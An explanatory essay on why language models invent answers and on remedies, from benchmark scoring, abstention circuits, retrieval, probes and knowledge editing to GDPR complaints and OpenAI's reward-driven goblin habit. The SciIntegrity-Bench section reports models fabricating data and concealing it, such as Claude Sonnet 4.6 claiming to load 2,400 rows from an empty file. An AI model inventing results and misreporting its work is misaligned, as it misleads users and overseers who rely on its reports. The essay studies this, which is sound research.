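OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent incorrectly, and abstained on 1 percent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent incorrectly, and abstained on 52 percent. The older model is therefore two points ahead on accuracy, but if one point were subtracted for each error, it would score −51 and the newer model −4.

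The arithmetic shows that common benchmarks reward guessing. How much this affects a particular model depends on how closely its developer trains towards benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues support that part of the argument with their survey of benchmarks, not a training experiment.

### How a familiar name can set off an answer

Later training does teach models to abstain, and researchers have traced part of the mechanism. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku's features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable concepts. One group of features is active by default and makes the model reply that it lacks the information to answer. When a question is about someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features become active and suppress the default, so Claude answers.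 An unfamiliar name, such as Michael Batkin, leaves the default active, and Claude declines.

The researchers then artificially activated the "known answer" features while asking Claude about Batkin, and it fairly consistently replied that he plays chess. This is better evidence than a correlation, because changing the features changed the reply.

Claude can also invent an answer without any tampering. If it recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person, the "known entity" features may still suppress its default of declining to answer, and it produces a plausible invention. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

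Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for a similar conflict in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Before the model wrote anything, they took the highest logit among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest among tokens that begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Unsure". The sign of the difference matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6 percent of cases. On questions that had no answer, or whose answer was missing from the supplied text, the models still favoured answering 27 percent of the time.

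A small set of components, typically about 5 percent of the total, accounted for much of this preference. Components that promoted answering acted in earlier layers, while those that promoted abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result. Amplifying the earlier components tenfold nearly eliminated mistaken abstentions, but amplifying the later ones a thousandfold hardly reduced the unsupported answers. Nguyen and colleagues used unanswerable questions, which differ from obscure ones, but their result also suggests that a model can answer despite carrying a signal to abstain.

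### Instructions to abstain

Telling a model to abstain when unsure failed on the question about Kalai's birthday but works well in some tests. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction alone stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from answering when they should have abstained, while GPT-3.5 Turbo still answered 6 percent of the time. One of the paper's two tests has 100 questions on which every answer counts as an error, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The other has only 50 items, too few to measure reliably how many good answers the instruction prevents.

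Prompts can also encourage invention. In *SciIntegrity-Bench*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) gave seven models research tasks that nobody could complete honestly. In three of the tasks, the data were missing or badly insufficient. The standard prompt included instructions not to stop, ask for clarification or report failure. To measure the effect of these instructions, the researchers ran each model on each of the three tasks three times with them and three times without them, for 63 runs in each condition.

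| Outcome | With pressure | Without pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Model completed the task with invented data | 57.1% | 55.6% |
| Model invented data and did not disclose it | 20.6% | 3.2% |

Removing the pressure made the models far more open about inventing data, but they still invented it almost as often. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a file with nine column headings and no rows. It reported loading 2,400 rows and issued a maintenance schedule for machines that did not appear in the file, without disclosing that it had invented the data.

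A better prompt might still reduce the invention. The second version only dropped the ban on stopping, and a fair test of prompting would also tell the models to stop if the data were missing. The researchers also labelled the outputs themselves and did not measure how well labellers agreed. Still, the small change in the first row makes it unlikely that the pressure prompt caused most of the invention.

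### Supplying a source

A prompt can help more with an obscure fact if it contains the fact, and retrieval can find the passage to include. In an experiment that Huang cites, GPT-4 answered questions about changing facts and false premises. Adding search results raised its accuracy by 47 percentage points when every claim in the answer had to be right, and by 31.4 points when only the main answer did. Increasing the number of retrieved items from one to five added 9.2 points under the stricter standard, while going from ten to fifteen added 2.

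Retrieval fails if the search misses the right passage, if the passage is wrong, or if the model overlooks it in a long prompt. Several passages that agree may be copies of a single article. Questions that require two facts are riskier, because if the first search identifies the wrong person, the model can still write a coherent answer about that person. Labelling which passages came from a search and which the model wrote itself raised accuracy by 2.1 points on one set of questions and lowered it by 0.7 on another.

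Where a reliable source exists, retrieval is probably the best remedy for invented answers about obscure facts. When a search finds nothing useful, the model has no more information than before, and a scoring rule that doesn't penalize wrong answers still rewards a guess.

### Filtering by confidence

Generating more answers helps little if the model lacks the fact. If the model guessed a person's birthday at random, even a perfect checker would need 365 drafts on average to find a correct one, and a checker that could recognise the right date could supply the answer without the model. Checking every claim against search results is possible, but a single sentence can contain tens of claims that each need several searches.

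A filter that needs less computation withholds answers in which the model has low confidence. The filter can estimate confidence from token probabilities, the model's own stated estimate, or a comparison of several answers to the same question. Semantic entropy, an example of the last approach, groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) distinguishes two properties of a confidence score. Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy, so 60 percent of the answers given 60 percent confidence are right. Discrimination means that the score separates right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right 60 percent of the time and gives every answer a score of 60 percent, the scores are perfectly calibrated, but a filter cannot use them to remove the wrong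 answers and keep the right ones.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Scores that separate right from wrong answers perfectly have an AUROC of 1, and random scores have an AUROC of 0.5. Published values for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, and GPT-4o mini reached only 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies.

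Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, 25 percent of them wrong, with nearly perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.71. To estimate what would be lost at such values, they withheld the answers with the lowest confidence until the error rate fell to 5 percent.

| AUROC | Valid answers discarded to cut errors from 25% to 5% |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% |
| 0.85 | About 28% |
| 0.95 or higher | Under 5% |

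The AUROC values of existing methods come from measurements, but the discarded shares come from simulated data and not from a working filter.

The 5 percent refers to all questions, including those the filter leaves unanswered. At an AUROC of 0.71, the filter would release about 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones per 100 questions, so 12 percent of the released answers would still be wrong. With the same simulated scores, reducing that share to 5 percent would mean discarding about 97 percent of the right answers. The 97 percent figure depends heavily on how the highest scores are assumed to be distributed, so real filters could do much better or worse.

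The measured values also come largely from older models such as GPT-4. They support the claim that confidence filters have had serious drawbacks. The stronger claim, that models may never separate truth from error well enough, is still a conjecture, as Yona and colleagues acknowledge.

### Contrasting two predictions

Contrastive decoding acts on the choice of each token. It makes two predictions for the next token and favours tokens that gain probability from one to the other. Huang gives a general formula for the score of a candidate token w:

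s(w) = a log p₊(w) − b log p₋(w).

Here p₊ is the preferred prediction, p₋ is a reference prediction, and a and b set their weights. The method also needs a rule that excludes implausible tokens. Without one, a token that is very unlikely under p₊ could score highest because it is even more unlikely under p₋.

In context-aware decoding, p₊ comes from the model with a supplied passage in its prompt and p₋ from the same model without it. The score is therefore higher for whatever the passage makes more likely. This helps when a model relies on outdated memory instead of a correct passage, but it can do harm when the passage is wrong.

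Suppose a treaty dates from 1842 but the passage gives 1824. For simplicity, treat each year as one token and set a = 2 and b = 1. Ranking tokens by s(w) is then the same as ranking them by p₊²/p₋.

| Year | Probability without passage | Probability with passage | p₊²/p₋ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1842 (right) | 60% | 50% | 0.42 |
| 1824 (wrong) | 2% | 40% | 8 |

Ordinary greedy decoding with the passage would still give the right year. Context-aware decoding would give the wrong one, 1824, because it favors answers that the passage makes more likely, and the passage makes 1824 twenty times as likely. If it sampled between the two years in proportion to the last column, it would pick 1824 about 95 percent of the time.

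Context-aware decoding has nothing to contrast when the model answers from memory. DoLa, another contrastive method, does not need a passage. It takes p₊ from the model's last layer and p₋ from an earlier one, so it favours tokens whose probability grows from the earlier layer to the last. That growth may reflect a fact that the later layers have retrieved or, as Huang points out, a mistake in which the model is becoming more confident.

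On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the 2023 model LLaMA-33B gave answers that were both true and informative 49.1 percent of the time with DoLa, up from 31.7 percent without it. The share of true answers fell from 62.5 to 56.4 percent, while the share of informative answers rose from 69 to 92.4 percent. The test counts a reply such as "I have no comment" as true but uninformative, so much of the gain probably came from answering more often. Answering more often could be worse for someone who asks about an obscure fact.

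Contrastive decoding with abstention lets a model decline to answer by combining logits from three prompts: the question alone, the question with a passage, and an instruction to abstain. The less confident the model's predictions from the first two prompts are, the more weight the third receives. The extra prompts require more computation at every step, and the method does not stop errors that the model makes confidently.

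### Steering the activations and watching for invented names

Activation steering changes a model's internal activations before the model computes its logits. In a common version, researchers record activations on true and false statements, take the average difference between them, and add a multiple of this vector to selected activations as the model writes. In an experiment that Huang cites, this method raised the share of true and informative answers from LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA from 30.5 to 42.3 percent. It also made the model worse at predicting ordinary web text. Cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, rose from 2.16 to 2.41, which means the typical probability fell by about 22 percent.

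The weights may contain both a common misconception and the truth, and steering can shift the balance between them, but it cannot supply a birthday that the weights do not contain. At most, it could make the model abstain, and the amplification experiments by Nguyen and colleagues suggest that stronger steering toward abstention does not always produce more of it. They had more success with a small classifier that used the activations of the same components to decide whether the model should answer. It made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own preference did, with 2.5 times fewer mistaken abstentions.

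In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, as the model writes.

1. A model wrote long answers to requests for as many specific details as possible.
2. Claude Sonnet 4, with access to web search, marked each entity in those answers as supported or unsupported.
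3. The probe learned to predict these labels from the activations h at a layer close to the end of the network. For each token it computes σ(w·h + b), where w and b are learned numbers and σ converts the result into a value between 0 and 1.
4. When the model writes new text, the probe scores each token in the same pass that produces it, at almost no extra cost. The score of an entity is the highest score among its tokens, because in a phrase such as "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong.

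On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy. Adding light fine-tuning with LoRA raised it to 0.90, but this slightly changes the model and so is partly a training intervention. Probes trained on long answers also worked on short questions, but those trained on short questions did much worse on long answers.

The labels limit how much one can conclude from these scores. A human checker agreed with 84 percent of a sample of 50 labels. In a test with errors planted in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 80.6 percent of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of unchanged entities. At those rates, if a fifth of the entities in a text were invented, about 44 percent of the system's flags would be wrong.

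A flag arrives early enough for a program to stop the answer, start a search or add a warning, though it does not correct the fact. Obeso and colleagues tried abstention after a flag as a proof of concept and reported better factual reliability. Their AUROC values are higher than most of those Yona and colleagues collected. But long answers mix easy and hard details, so these values do not imply that a probe could filter answers to hard questions alone without discarding many correct ones.

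### Training models to abstain

Training can teach a model to abstain, as Claude's default behavior and gpt-5-thinking-mini's 52 percent abstention rate suggest. Suitable examples are harder to write than they seem, because "I don't know" is the right answer only if the model hasn't learned the fact. Since the model's knowledge changes during training, a fixed set of examples can teach it to express doubt about facts it has learned, or to answer confidently when it should not.

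Yona and colleagues point to other difficulties. Training with rewards often makes models more overconfident than their base versions. In one project, models learned to confess to deliberate violations of safety rules but not to hallucinations. Extended reasoning has often made models hallucinate more and abstain less. Adding knowledge to a model lets it answer questions it would otherwise need to decline, and developers can even edit a single fact into its weights, but some questions will always fall outside what it has learned.

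Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures knowledge and abstention with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and is the share of those on which the model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4 percent.

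This rate is not the share of all questions that a model gets wrong. Consider two imaginary models, one that often guesses and one with the same rate as Gemini 4 Argon:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70% | 30% |
| Hallucination rate | 60% | 4% |
| Wrong answers, out of all questions | 18% | 2.8% |
| Abstentions, out of all questions | 12% | 67.2% |
| Right minus wrong | 52 | 27.2 |

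Model A would suit someone who can check the answers, and model B someone who cannot. The last row corresponds to the firm's net score, which runs from −100 to 100 and does not penalize abstaining. A model can also have a low hallucination rate and very little knowledge. In an earlier 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion weights, had the lowest rate, at 1 percent.

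Net scores have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test, the best models scored only slightly above zero, and in the earlier 2026 ranking GPT-6 Astra led with 44. The firm has revised the test at least once, so the comparison is rough. Better recall accounts for part of the improvement, since the highest accuracy rose from 67 percent in that ranking to 79 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. The low rate for Gemini 4 Argon suggests that training can also change how often a model guesses. Declining more questions may have lost it some correct answers, but how many is unknown.

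Developers also publish their own hallucination rates, which can change within hours. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch announcement first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI changed to 2 percent a few hours later. The same revision lowered the figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2 to 9.4 percent. OpenAI said it had made fixes so the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the available models' performance. A hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing the questions, the scoring method and the denominator.

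### Whether invented answers are inevitable

Several theorems seem to imply that no method can eliminate invented answers. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier form of the result about facts that appear once. Their version applies to calibrated models and to facts that nobody could infer from other facts.

Another kind of proof uses diagonalisation. It starts with a numbered list of all possible models and a numbered list of questions. It defines the true answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the true answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong about at least one question. The argument is valid, but it does not show how often a model will be wrong about the questions people ask.

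A third result is that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or leave out many valid ones.

Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a program that answers from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. The calibration theorem does not apply to it because its probabilities no longer match those of ordinary text. The other two theorems do not apply because it does not have to answer every question or cover every valid statement. The theorems therefore rule out a model that always answers and is never wrong, but they do not establish how useful a model that never invents anything could be.

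Yona and colleagues propose that a model should express doubt instead of either stating an answer as fact or withholding it. Suppose a model has well-calibrated confidence of 60 percent in each of 100 answers. Withholding them all would lose 60 right answers, and stating them all as facts would mislead the user 40 times. If the model marks each answer as uncertain, the user gets the 60 right answers and a reason to check.

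The wording must match the model's actual confidence, because a hedge on every answer would give the user no information. Yona and colleagues measure this confidence by sampling more answers to the same question and counting how many contradict the original, then compare it with how certain the wording sounds. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to the confidence, leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

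This goal is easier to reach than perfect accuracy because it depends only on the model's own behaviour, not on the state of the world. But a model can meet it while giving false answers. A false date with a hedge is still false, and a user may ignore the hedge. A model that gives the same wrong birthday in every sample would earn a perfect score by stating it without any doubt.

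## False statements about a named person

A model can invent a crime in the same way it invents a birthday, and the invented crime does more harm. A Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, near their home in Trondheim, had tried to murder a third, and had received Norway's maximum sentence of 21 years. According to the complaint that the Austrian digital rights group noyb filed for him in March 2025, nobody has ever accused Holmen of any crime (noyb, 2025).

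Some of the details were true. Holmen comes from Trondheim and has three sons, and the age gap in the story was close to a real one. A reader who knew him could therefore have recognised him and believed the rest.

Better prompting does little to help someone in Holmen's position. Neighbours or employers who type in his name might believe the story, and he cannot control how they word the question. Any remedy has to come from the company that runs the model.

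### What noyb asked for and what OpenAI offered

Both of noyb's complaints about invented claims are based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which also applies in Norway. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and requires companies to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay.

The earlier complaint, from April 2024, concerned a wrong date of birth. noyb did not name the person, but its founder, Max Schrems, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that it was him. ChatGPT repeatedly gave wrong dates instead of responding that it did not have the information. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could block data on prompts containing his name only by blocking all information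 about him.

In the Holmen case, noyb asked the Norwegian authority to make OpenAI delete the false output and fine-tune the model to give accurate results about Holmen. It also suggested a fine. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) argues that blocking is not enough, because the GDPR covers data a company processes internally as well as data it shows to users. In the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, OpenAI said that the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since updated its models.

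### Where the complaints stand

Neither complaint has led to a decision. In late October 2026, two and a half years after filing the birth-date complaint, noyb still listed it as pending in *Artificial Intelligence*, a list of its cases. The Austrian authority first attempted a settlement, then concluded that the case was not for Austria alone to handle. According to noyb's log of the case, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025.

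The Holmen complaint took a similar route. noyb had argued that Norway should decide it because OpenAI's Dublin office had no real say over the model, but by June 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority. According to noyb, the case was still pending in late November 2026. The commission's report on its supervision of AI products, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), has separate headings for six data protection issues, including transparency and data minimisation, but none for accuracy.

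A taskforce of the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, reported on ChatGPT in May 2024. It found that users are likely to take the outputs as accurate even when they are not (quoted in Hummel, 2024, *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards*). It also wrote that warnings help users avoid misreading an answer but "are not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle" (quoted in ITPro, *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*).

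In *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), France's data protection authority, the CNIL, says that an output about an identifiable person may be personal data even if it is completely false. The CNIL accepts that a company generally cannot identify which weights correspond to one person. If the company still has the training data, it can correct the data and retrain the model, and it may group many requests into one periodic retraining. The CNIL adds in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* that disproportionate cost and complexity can count against a request.

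One legal question that comes before accuracy is whether every invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data. In October 2026, Jansen argued in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. The Holmen story would qualify as personal data on that test, since ChatGPT presented it as a biography.

Court rulings have so far left the accuracy duty largely unsettled. In March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled a €15 million fine that Italy's data protection regulator had imposed on OpenAI. The court decided the case on jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged infringements, as ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains.

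Other courts have considered whether a company is liable for false AI output that it publishes. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) describes a Munich ruling that Google was directly liable for false statements about two publishers in AI Overviews, the summaries it places above search results. Google is contesting the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026). Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that a US court allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to proceed with a defamation suit over false statements by Google's AI. Liability gives companies a reason to stop a false statement quickly, whether or not they can correct the model.

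### A filter on names

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and ChatGPT could soon write it again. *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (Edwards, 2024) listed other names that still had this effect. They included Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as convicted in a bribery case, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom it had falsely accused of sexual harassment. *AI Hallucinations and the GDPR* (Christakis) cites press reports of both incidents.

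OpenAI did not publish the rule, but the behaviour fits a simple program that checks each reply for listed names as the text appears on the screen and ends the reply at the first match. Such a program works as an output filter, even though it runs while the model is writing, because it does not change the model's choices and only prevents the user from seeing the rest.

The filter blocks every reply that contains a blocked name. This stops false accusations, but also correct biographies, summaries of the person's published work and letters addressed to them.

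Filtering out a name also affects everyone else who has it. If 500 people are called David Mayer and the filter blocks the name because one of them has a grievance, the model can't mention the other 499 either. Edwards pointed out that someone could deliberately interrupt ChatGPT by hiding a blocked name in an image or web page that a user asks about.

An output filter leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model can repeat a false claim about a person if a developer reaches it through a service without the filter, or if a user describes the person without naming them.

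A narrower filter could block a name only when it appears near words such as "murder" or "prison". This would let most true statements through, but not all. Since March 2025, an accurate answer about Holmen would probably mention that ChatGPT falsely called him a murderer, and the filter would block that sentence too. A keyword rule cannot distinguish an accusation from its correction, so the filter would need a model that can, and that model would also wrongly allow some statements and wrongly block others.

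A name filter is still a reasonable first response. An operator can add a name in minutes, remove it just as easily, and be certain that the exact name will not appear. The filter does not affect answers on other subjects. For a private person, about whom the public needs little information, stopping a false accusation of murder may matter more than losing true statements.

The CNIL accepts filters where retraining would be disproportionate, but it prefers general rules against producing personal data over blacklists of names, PPC Land reports. A general rule works before anyone complains. For example, a system could refuse to attribute a criminal conviction to anyone unless it has a source. Such a rule would have stopped the story about Holmen the first time, whereas a blacklist would have worked only after he discovered it.

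### Finding and changing one fact in the weights

Knowledge editing aims to correct the model itself without retraining it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced ROME, short for rank-one model editing. It first looks for the place where a model recalls a fact, using a procedure called causal tracing:

1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the researchers record its activations. It gives "Seattle" a high probability.
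2. They run it again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" collapses.
3. They repeat the noisy run many times, each time restoring the recorded activations at one layer and one position in the text. If this brings "Seattle" back, those activations matter for recalling the fact.

For many facts, the largest effects came from the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. A feed-forward block is the part of a layer that processes each position separately. ROME treats the block's final weight matrix, W, as a lookup table. The key is a list of numbers, k, that represents the subject, and the value is the product Wk.

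To change the fact, ROME searches for a value v* that makes the model produce the new answer, and then changes the matrix so that the subject's key k* returns v*:

new W = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

The matrix C records how often ordinary text uses each direction among the keys. Multiplying the new matrix by k* gives exactly v*. For any other key k, the output moves by the same vector v* − Wk*, scaled by

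(k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

Suppose each key has only two numbers, the edited subject has the key (1, 1), and another subject has the key (0, 1). If C weighted both directions equally, the other subject would receive 50 percent of the change. If ordinary text uses the second direction nine times as heavily as the first, C has the values 1 and 9 on its diagonal, and the share falls to 10 percent. The formula thus protects frequently used directions, but it rarely reduces the side effect to zero.

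A later method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers and calculates many edits together. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022) used it to insert 10,000 facts at once.

Both methods did well in their original tests, but one of the main measures was lenient. It counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one. An edited model could pass by giving the new answer a probability of 2 percent and the old one 1 percent, and still write something else nearly every time.

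### How edits perform in use

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) later cast doubt on the location step. It found that the layers where causal tracing detected a fact were often not the best ones to edit. An edit can evidently override a fact somewhere other than where the model normally recalls it. Editing can still be useful, but a successful edit does not prove that the researchers found and replaced a stored fact.

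If an edit changes a person's birthplace from Oslo to Vienna, the model's answer about their country of birth should change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* that editing methods often failed to update related facts like this. Stating the new fact in the prompt gave the best scores.

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested model edits on questions that the models had answered wrongly. Under realistic conditions, single edits succeeded 38.5 percent of the time, compared with about 96 percent in earlier work.

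Much of the gap came from teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies the correct earlier tokens of the answer before checking the next one, so an early mistake does not affect later tokens. Suppose an answer has five tokens and the model gets each one right 90 percent of the time when the earlier tokens are correct. Its token accuracy under teacher forcing is 90 percent, but when it writes the answer alone, only 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, of its answers are entirely right.

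The methods did even worse when Yang, Sun and colleagues applied edits one after another, and they failed badly by 1,000 edits. A company that handles individual complaints could easily exceed that number. The European Union has about 450 million inhabitants, so if one in 100,000 asked for a correction, the company would need 4,500 edits for them alone.

Newer methods tolerate more edits. AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, restricts each change to directions that leave the outputs for a large sample of other keys untouched. In the formula above, this is meant to reduce the share of the change that reaches those keys to zero. It improved the performance of earlier locate-and-edit methods by 36.7 percent on average. *UltraEdit* (Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports high accuracy after up to a million edits.

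A model that stores a million edits may still not use them sensibly. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) found that the performance of leading editing methods collapsed on simple negated questions. This suggests that an edit may teach the model to produce certain words after a name, whatever the question means. Such an edit could be dangerous for someone falsely accused of a crime, because "was convicted" and "was never convicted" differ only by a negation.

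### How unlearning differs

Editing replaces one answer with another, while unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training data. An unlearned model is usually judged against one retrained from the start without those data. Retraining meets this standard by definition but takes a great deal of computation, so researchers look for smaller changes to the weights that have nearly the same effect.

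*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests this with models trained on profiles of 200 fictitious authors, each consisting of 20 questions and answers. Because the authors do not exist, the models could not have learned about them from other text, and the researchers could train a comparison model that had never seen the profiles to be forgotten. None of the standard unlearning methods they tried made a model behave as if it had never learned those profiles.

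Some apparent forgetting is also easy to undo. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. The models retained 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. Quantizing the weights to four bits, which saves memory by storing them less precisely, raised the figure to 83 percent. The unlearning had altered the weights so little that rounding cancelled much of the change.

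Even perfect unlearning might not help Holmen. The result would be equivalent to a model trained without any text about him, and models tend to invent biographies for people missing from their training data. The model might no longer mention Trondheim or the three sons but still write that he had committed a crime.

### When there is no single false fact to change

The birth-date complaint is relatively well suited to model editing because there is one correct date to insert, but inserting it would put more of the complainant's personal data into the model.

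The story about Holmen is harder to correct because there may be no false fact in the weights. Jansen points out that a hallucination is new content, not a copy of incorrect training data. The model may have learned something about Holmen, since it is unlikely to have got his home town and number of sons right by chance. The false murder claim probably came from patterns that many texts share, such as the way news reports introduce a little-known person who "gained attention". Deleting those patterns would damage the model's ability to write about real crimes.

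Removing one continuation also leaves the others in place. The figures below are made-up probabilities for what a model might write about a private person, before and after an edit that removes only the murder story.

| Continuation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted murderer (false) | 30% | 0% |
| Local politician (false) | 25% | 36% |
| Retired footballer (false) | 25% | 36% |
| "I have no information about him" | 20% | 29% |

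Removing the worst accusation helps somewhat, but softmax redistributes its probability among the remaining outputs. The model still generates a made-up biography 71 percent of the time, down from 80 percent.

A better goal is for the model to decline to answer. Someone editing the model could try to link the person's name to "I have no information", or weaken the "known entity" signal that Anthropic found could suppress Claude's default of declining. Doing this for each name would again require someone to complain first. Training the model to decline questions about private people in general would also protect those who have never checked what it writes about them. The fine-tuning that noyb requests could do this, though the model would sometimes withhold true information.

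### Looking the person up

By the time noyb filed the Holmen complaint, OpenAI had updated ChatGPT to search the internet when someone asks who a person is. According to noyb, ChatGPT no longer calls Holmen a murderer. Search, like other retrieval, changes what the model reads, so this fits Cohen and colleagues' finding that putting a fact in the prompt worked better than editing the weights.

It is less clear how much of the improvement is due to search. OpenAI had also replaced the model, and the complaint drew worldwide press coverage, so a search for Holmen's name now finds articles explaining that the story is false. Most people wrongly accused will have no such articles. A fair test would be to ask the same model about many private people, with search on and off, and count the invented claims in each condition.

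noyb's remaining objection is that the false information may still be in the model. This is difficult to settle, since the weights may never have contained the story as such. In practical terms, though, search gives no protection when the system does not use it, for example when a developer runs the model without a search tool. It may also find a different person with the same name.

A model can also invent claims after searching. In the Munich case, the false claims about the two publishers did not appear in the pages that Google's summary linked to. An output filter could catch this kind of error by checking whether the linked pages support each claim about a named person. This is easier than deciding whether a claim is true, because the filter can compare the claim with the text of the pages. But if a linked page contains a false accusation, the filter will let the claim through.

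## A verbal habit learned in training: OpenAI's goblins

A model's answer can be true and well formed and still contain something its developer did not want. In late 2025, OpenAI's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026) recounts that when one user asked about converting a presentation, ChatGPT blamed the difficulty on a "tidy little file-format goblin". The metaphor is an error of style, not of fact or structure, because it misleads nobody about file formats and breaks no rule of form.

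A single creature metaphor is hardly an error. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need", so the fault is how often the creatures appear across many answers.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) gives the company's account of the cause. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI investigated its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, and it did not find the numbers especially alarming at the time.

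The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time there was a clue to its source. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the system prompt (instructions that the developer places before the conversation) for one option, "Nerdy", included a request for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses did.

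### How the habit spread

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, and a scoring system gives each one a number called the reward. Training then changes the weights so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

OpenAI used one such reward to teach the Nerdy style. Its account of what followed has four steps:

1. The reward favoured creature words. OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", and in 76.2 percent of the datasets it audited, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with those words higher.
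2. Training on this reward made the words more common in answers written under the Nerdy prompt.
3. The words also became more common in answers written without that prompt, by nearly the same relative proportion, although OpenAI had applied the reward only with the prompt.
4. OpenAI reused some of the model's answers as examples for fine-tuning, and these taught the habit again.

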